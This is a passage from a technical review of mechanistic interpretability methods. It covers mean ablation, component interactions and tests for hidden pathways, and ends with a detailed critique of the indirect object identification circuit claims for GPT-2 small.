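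They tested this with statements that a model had to judge true or false, each paired with a statement that had the opposite answer. If a neuron has the activation $a(x)$ on one statement, and $\mu$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two, then inserting a value $v$ delivers a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - \mu}{a(x) - \mu}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal intact, 0 removes it and $-1$ reverses it. With mean ablation, the dose varies by prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 2.5. Mean ablation then gives a dose of 0.5 on the true statement, which halves the signal, and $-0.5$ on the false one, which reverses the signal at half strength. Zero ablation gives doses that are larger in magnitude, $-2$ on the true statement and $2$ on the false one.

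Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose for the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict in each of four models, and measured how much certain later neurons and directions contributed to the answer. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they could test, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The responses were nearly linear between doses of 1 and $-1$. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ predicted the responses at 0.5 and $-0.5$ fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

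These straight lines are relevant to mean-field disruption because the average of the two real activations has a dose of 0. A later neuron that reacted specifically to averages would respond more at 0 than at either end, and a large bump of this kind would have spoiled the fit. The midpoint therefore appears to be unremarkable in this case, though the evidence is limited to a narrow task and to later neurons and directions chosen because they write words for truth or falsity.

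### A component's own effect and its interactions

A different approach is to ask how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study patching, in which a component's activation on a prompt $x$ gives way to its activation on a counterfactual prompt $x'$. Let $Y(x)$ and $Y(x')$ be the scores in normal runs on the two prompts. Let $Y(x, M')$ be the score on $x$ with the component's activation from $x'$, and $Y(x', M)$ the score on $x'$ with its activation from $x$. Then

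$$\underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x, M')}_{\text{measured effect}} = \underbrace{Y(x', M) - Y(x')}_{\text{own effect}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The own effect is what the component achieves when everything else in the network is processing the counterfactual prompt. The interaction is the rest of the measured effect, and it arises because the patched value now sits alongside activations from a different prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

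$$|\text{interaction}| \le |\delta_M|\,|\delta_B|\,\max\|H\|,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point, and $\max\|H\|$ is the greatest curvature of the score in the region spanned by the four runs. If later layers are affine in that region, the interaction is zero.

This can distinguish two toy components that mean, zero and resample ablation could not. Both output $-1$ or $+1$. The useful one gives the model a logit difference of 2 in favour of the right name. The other is useless, but if its output doesn't match that of a second component, the right name's logit falls by twice the difference between the two outputs. The counterfactual prompt for the useful component has the other name as its right answer, while the one for the useless component keeps the same right answer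 but reverses the signs of that component and the one it has to match.

| Run | Useful component: logit difference for the original name | Matching component: change in the right logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Original prompt, component patched | $-2$ | $-4$ |
| Counterfactual prompt | $-2$ | 0 |
| Counterfactual prompt, component patched | 2 | $-4$ |

Both components have a measured effect of 4. The useful one has an own effect of 4 and no interaction. The matching one has an own effect of $-4$ and an interaction of 8, because patching it in either direction does harm.

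Opposite signs like these are a warning, but they don't prove that a component is useless. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that detect repeated names has a measured effect of 0.181 on the IOI logit difference and an own effect of $-0.142$. Information about a repeated name helps in a prompt where a name repeats, and unsurprisingly doesn't help in an ABC prompt, where no name repeats.

How often the two quantities disagree depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads by average measured effect and again by average own effect:

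| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | A noun changes number | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Giving an end year later than the start year | The start year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | ABC prompt with three new names | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with ABC prompts in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for the task about years in GPT-2 XL. This fits the bound, because prompts that differ more move the activations further. It also means ABC prompts, which are a sensible source for an average, tend to produce large interactions.

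The interactions are often part of the mechanism. The head that contributes most to copying the right name in GPT-2 small has an own effect of 2.575 logits but a measured effect of 0.294, because other heads make up for most of its loss. An induction head that helps detect the repeated name has an own effect of just 0.020 but a measured effect of 1.082, because it works through later heads. A large interaction therefore isn't enough to show mean-field disruption, and a head with a small measured effect may still matter. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zero-ablating heads one at a time barely separated the known backup heads from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the three main copying heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

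Interactions among many components can be larger still. On 1,000 IOI prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with those from an ABC prompt, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing the smaller set did more damage on 860 of the prompts.

Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help the model while the circuit is intact. But when the circuit had already been replaced, replacing them too raised it by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. More than a fifth of the damage in the 26-head test disappears when the other 118 heads no longer process the original prompt.

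This result complicates necessity tests, which usually treat the entire fall as the circuit's contribution. Some of the fall came from how the rest of the network behaved without the circuit. Those other heads weren't necessarily malfunctioning. They may normally push the output towards the repeated name while the circuit counteracts them, in which case the model does need the circuit.

The theorem about own effects concerns patches from a counterfactual input, so applying it to averages is an extension. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the averages Wang and colleagues inserted, and that mean ablation therefore defines no such split. The proof's algebra would still hold if the rest of the residual stream also took its mean value, because it only compares the score at four points. But the "own effect" would then describe a component surrounded by averages, and it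 is unclear why that would matter.

This problem doesn't affect the interaction between two ablated components, which is the damage from ablating both minus the summed damage from ablating each alone. It can be calculated with any replacement value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used averages to calculate it for the first four MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the task about years. Ablating the second block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

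Repeating the calculation with activations from paired prompts instead of averages gave each of the six pairs of blocks an interaction of the same sign as with averages, and the values never differed by more than 0.05. A larger gap would have been likely if the averages had disrupted later layers in a way that the paired-prompt activations did not. The comparison covers only one task and four blocks, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of this kind, and it shows no sign of a problem specific to the mean.

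### Whether later neurons left their normal range

The remaining question is whether an ablation makes later layers do something that they never do on ordinary inputs. An unusual activation doesn't settle this. Grant and colleagues define a change $v$ as harmless to a later computation $\psi$ if

$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$$

for every natural activation $h$ under consideration. A change can satisfy this when $\psi$ covers everything up to the output and still fail it for a layer along the way, if a later layer cancels the difference. It is then harmless to a claim about the model's answers but harmful to a claim about that intermediate layer.

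Pernicious changes activate a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave dormant. Some of the consequences can go unnoticed on the prompts a researcher uses. In one of Grant and colleagues' small circuits, an intervention switches an input from class B to class A, as intended, but by activating a normally silent neuron. This neuron also brings the circuit closer to a third class. A signal from elsewhere in the prompt would normally have to be at least 1 to produce that class, but now any value above 0.75 produces it. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, though no one can test every context.

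In September 2026, Liu and Chen tested whether the distance between the inserted activation and the nearest real ones reveals the bad cases. They built hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, they added neurons whose thresholds were just above the highest input that any benchmark prompt produced, so the neurons were silent on all of those prompts and didn't change the models' answers. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions designed to switch a model's answer, such as from "he" to "she", and repeated each one with the added neurons turned off. They counted a switch as a wrong-mechanism success if it depended on those neurons.

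Distance at the intervention site did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activations had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, because the successes that relied on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change. Across both tasks, the AUC never exceeded 0.62. Reporting that an inserted average closely resembles real activations, as the study of Gemma's verbal confidence did, therefore provides little reassurance.

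Testing the later layers directly worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron over natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range and measured how much of the new decision disappeared. This measure identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range.

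It often failed when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unnatural. In these cases, the AUC dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it was only 0.48 for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers can adapt the same test to mean ablation. They record the range of each later neuron on ordinary task prompts, insert the average, and compare the damage with and without clamping the neurons to those ranges. If clamping removes most of the damage, the damage depended on neurons leaving their usual range. In the toy network where a component outputs 0 or 2 and the model never uses it, the harmful neuron is always 0 on real prompts, so clamping would hold it at 0 and remove the entire 2-logit loss. Clamping would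 also expose the matching component, provided the neurons that detect a mismatch are silent on ordinary inputs. It could miss the harmful neuron if that neuron were sometimes active for other reasons.

Clamping is itself an intervention, so later components may compensate for it. Liu and Chen also clamped only MLP neurons at the final token, so a disturbance could still travel through attention or affect other positions.

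Their results for unmodified models are the best available evidence on how common hidden pathways are. When they copied a whole activation from another prompt, no success in any model or task depended mainly on neurons outside their normal range. When they added the difference between two group averages, at most 0.2% of successes did. The 0.8% maximum for GPT-2 and Pythia came from a method that searches for an effective direction.

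The exception was a rate of about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, which came from a version of this search that excludes the most obvious directions. The neurons involved were also active on ordinary prompts, but the intervention pushed them further than usual. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there was no planted pathway to confirm the mechanism.

In models with planted pathways, the test used the same threshold and flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that individual neurons seldom leave their range in a way that matters, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values.

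Both studies tested patching and related interventions that steer a model towards another answer, not mean ablation. An average may be less natural than an activation copied from a real prompt, so disruption could be more common under mean ablation. But averaging one head usually changes the residual stream much less than replacing the whole stream at a token. The low rates are compatible with the large excess damage that Li and Janson measured, because a misleading value can lower the score while every later neuron stays within its range. They do count against assuming that averages routinely activate dormant parts of a network, so anyone who dismisses a mean-ablation result on those grounds should be able to identify the dormant neurons that were activated.

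## Judging a published claim: the indirect object identification circuit

The IOI circuit is the best-studied result that depends partly on mean ablation. A reviewer can check the original claims against both the paper and later experiments that used other replacement values.

### The circuit and its score

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the remaining one. They assigned 26 attention heads to seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

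| Class | Heads | Proposed role in the "Mary and John" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name occurred earlier |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to send the same signal of repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
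| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over ABC prompts, computed separately for each template and position. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the isolated circuit's was about 3.10, or 87% of that.

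This test left all MLP blocks intact, and the task depends on them. Knocking out every MLP block after the first changed the logit difference to $-1.1$. The claim that 26 heads suffice therefore means that they suffice together with all the MLP blocks.

The averages were also noisy. In a post accompanying *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% using averages of only about four prompts each. They suspect that the code divided the intended number of prompts among the templates. An average of four activations is typically half as far from the true mean as a single activation is, and Miller and colleagues think such averages push the model towards particular wrong names. Larger averages gave higher scores, so the 87% is partly due to the small reference set.

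In the appendix, the first row of Wang and colleagues' table of minimality results implies that the isolated circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 rather than 3.10, which would be 74% of the full model's. They don't explain the discrepancy. It may come from different prompts or averages, and a reviewer should ask about it.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be highly faithful without including everything the model uses. A hand-picked circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better on completeness.

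A circuit $C$ is complete in their sense if it behaves like the full model $M$ even after both lose the same heads. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score for a set of heads $K$ is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

The score was small when $K$ was a random subset of the circuit or a whole class of heads. A greedy search for bad cases found sets with scores up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

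The gap of 3.09 suggests that the circuit lacks important heads, but some of it could come from how the averages used for ablation interact with the loss of $K$. $C \setminus K$ runs with averages in almost every head, while $M \setminus K$ has them in only a few. A search for the largest gap would favour sets where this interaction adds to it.

The minimality test requires that, for each head, there is a set $K$ such that removing the head as well as $K$, rather than $K$ alone, noticeably changes the circuit's logit difference. Every head passed, but some only barely. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's score. With a threshold this low and no random heads for comparison, the test does little to rule out mean-field disruption.

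Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that the test can also pass components that together contribute nothing. Their example uses zero ablation and two constants that cancel, but the same thing can happen with averages. If one head always raises the right name's logit by 1 and another always lowers it by 1, averaging either head changes the score, so both pass, even though averaging both changes nothing.

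### Are the heads sufficient?

The sufficiency result is more robust than the exact score. Only attention heads move information between token positions, and the averages outside the circuit contain nothing about which name repeats in the test prompt. If the last position still favours the right name, that information must have travelled through the 26 heads, since disruption can't supply it.

Disruption can strengthen or weaken the model's preference for the name. It could weaken the circuit's signal and make the circuit look less sufficient than it is, or it could amplify the signal, which may be why the score rose to nearly 150% when Miller and colleagues averaged connections instead of whole heads. The test also can't show that the intact model relies on this route, since the route might matter more when everything else is held constant.

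Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the circuit without averages, using activations from prompts containing other names. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, which is a demanding comparison. It was not equivalent to the full model, since its logit difference exceeded the model's on only 24% of prompts. About 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little effect.

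An average can hide bad failures on individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the full model differed most under resample ablation, and found serious disagreement even on ordinary IOI prompts.

### Are they necessary?

Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of ablating the whole circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, which would directly test whether the circuit is necessary. When they ablated the three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the right name. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight of these heads with the largest direct effects backup name movers, and suggested that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing parts.

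The averages probably did not create the backup response, since it also appeared in a later experiment that used zeros instead. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, replacing the name movers' outputs with zeros lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

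The response also depended on which heads were missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and effect on the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. The method's AUC for identifying them was 0.40, compared with about 0.94 when the name movers were removed. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation was frozen, so rescaling wasn't the main cause.

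Self-repair therefore hides much of the name movers' importance. Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, again with resampled activations. But the remaining model's scores depended on the intact model's ($p = 0.01$), so some relevant information lay outside the circuit. The size of the damage is hard to interpret, because replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads with those from ABC prompts did more harm than doing the same for all 144 heads.

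Necessity is thus fairly well supported for the group, though mostly by later work. It is much weaker for individual heads.

### Do they have their stated roles?

Most of the evidence for the roles doesn't involve averages. The name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the representation of each name by a head's weights to see what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

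"Interpretability in the Wild" uses path patching to trace connections. This method replaces a head's activation along chosen paths with its activation on one ABC prompt, while the other heads keep their normal values. The model did produce the inserted activation on a real prompt, but that activation can clash with the rest of the current prompt.

The most convincing experiment concerns the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues thought that these heads send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its earlier position. They inserted the heads' activations from prompts in which one or both signals differed, and measured the logit difference:

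| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | $-0.99$ |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | $-1.96$ |
| Reversed | 1.77 | $-3.16$ |

The results are close to $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is the position signal and $t$ is the name signal. Each is 1 when original and $-1$ when reversed, and $t$ is 0 for an unrelated name. General damage might well pull the score towards zero, but it would be a strange coincidence if it also almost exactly reversed the model's preference when both signals were reversed.

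One test changed the prompts rather than the activations. If the model relies on detecting repetition, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make errors more likely. An extra sentence about "Mary" lowered the logit difference to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts. With an extra sentence about "John", the figures were 3.64 and 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so it supports the algorithm more than the choice of heads.

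The backup class is the weakest. Its membership depends on an experiment that replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, and on a 2% threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only four of its eight heads closely resemble name movers. Another, head 9.7, attends to the second "John" and makes the model less likely to predict it. Head 0.10, one of the three duplicate-token heads, is also doubtful because, unlike the other two, it didn't detect duplicates in sequences of random tokens.

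### Is the circuit specific to the task?

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how ablating the circuit affects other tasks. But they found that most of the name movers and backups also promote the right next token in repeated random sequences, so these heads aren't specific to IOI.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides some evidence against general damage. Removing the name movers and the eight backups changed predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for removing the name movers and eight random heads. But this test covers only 11 of the 26 heads, and unrelated text is an easier test than a related task such as subject–verb agreement. Ablating with averages from ABC prompts would be a poor test on other tasks, because it would insert signals about names where none belong and could make even a specific circuit look like general infrastructure.

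### Checking the framework's verdict

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the circuit "causally suggestive" overall and lists both confound control and specificity as not tested. This is fair for the original paper's faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores, which all rely on mean ablation. But *Case Study* is wrong to add that all the analysis uses mean ablation, because the original paper also uses path patching and includes the experiment on the two signals.

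Several of its other statements don't match the papers:

| Mechanistic Validity | What the papers report |
|---|---|
| Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46 | 0.46 is the gap between the full model and the isolated circuit. Ablating the name movers lowers the score by 5%, to about 3.4. |
| Ablating head 9.9 alone costs about 1.2 | Removing it from the isolated circuit costs 0.36. Ablating all three name movers in the full model costs about 0.18. |
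| The paper includes a baseline of random components of equal size | The baseline is the hand-picked circuit of 13 heads. |
| Nobody patched the link from duplicate-token to S-inhibition heads | Wang and colleagues patched it, and found the duplicate-token heads this way. |
| Faithfulness falls below 50% under resampling | Resampling lowers the score, but the text gives no percentage. |

Mechanistic Validity first makes the mistake of reporting 87% as both the circuit's sufficiency and the name movers' necessity. This is easy to miss because the arithmetic works for both. A circuit that comes within 0.46 of 3.56 keeps 87%, and a fall from 3.56 to 0.46 would be a loss of 87%. The correct necessity for the name movers is about 0.05, which is below the paper's own threshold of 0.10.

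The "below 50%" figure is harder to verify. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes scores under resampling as systematically lower, but shows the scores only in box plots. A caption mentions scores above 100% and below 0% under other methods, so some scores under 50% would not be surprising, but the text never attributes a typical score below 50% to resampling alone. A reviewer shouldn't repeat the number until someone reports the median and the exact settings.

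Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* nevertheless uses it to call the circuit's sufficiency "disconfirmed", although the case study gives sufficiency a conditional pass. The conditional pass is the better judgment. Resampling inserts other names, which can lower the score by adding wrong information. Even with resampled activations, Shi and colleagues found the circuit significantly more faithful than random circuits.

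### What a report should state

Much of this confusion comes from details that a paper can state in a few lines. For a mean-ablation result, a reader needs:

- **Reference set:** which prompts supply the averages, how many stand behind each average, and whether any are also test prompts.
- **Positions:** where the averages go, and whether each position and template has its own.
- **Site:** whether the experiment replaces whole outputs or single connections, at what point in the network, and which components stay intact. For IOI, this means mentioning the MLP blocks.
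- **Replacement values:** the same score under at least one clearly different value, preferably resampled activations. A fitted constant helps too, since Li and Janson found that much of the damage from means on IOI was avoidable.
- **Controls:** matched random components, a related task, and a check for backups.
- **Metric and spread:** the raw scores with and without the ablation, the order of averaging and division, and the range across prompts, including the worst cases.

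A circuit found by a search also needs a measure of stability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) obtained many different IOI circuits from GPT-2 small by varying the search settings, including the type of intervention, and recommends reporting stability routinely.

### One claim at three strengths

Someone might summarize the original result as "GPT-2 small uses a dedicated circuit of 26 heads to identify indirect objects." The 87% figure can't support that claim, only the first of the three versions below. The other two need more evidence.

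| Strength | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | "With all other heads fixed at their ABC averages and the MLP blocks intact, these 26 heads kept 87% of the average logit difference." | One mean-ablation test with a full description of the averages |
| Intermediate | "These 26 heads can carry the information GPT-2 small needs to choose the right name, and the intact model relies on them as a group." | Sufficiency under other replacement values, and more damage from ablating the circuit than from ablating matched random sets |
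| Strong | "GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other, using 26 heads that specialise in this task." | Interventions that change the answer as each role predicts, and little damage to related tasks |

The modest version of the claim is safe once someone explains the 2.62 in the appendix. Later work with resampled activations largely supports the intermediate version. The strong version goes too far because it uses the word "specialise" and covers all 26 heads. A claim limited to the algorithm and the roles of the name movers and S-inhibition heads would be well supported.
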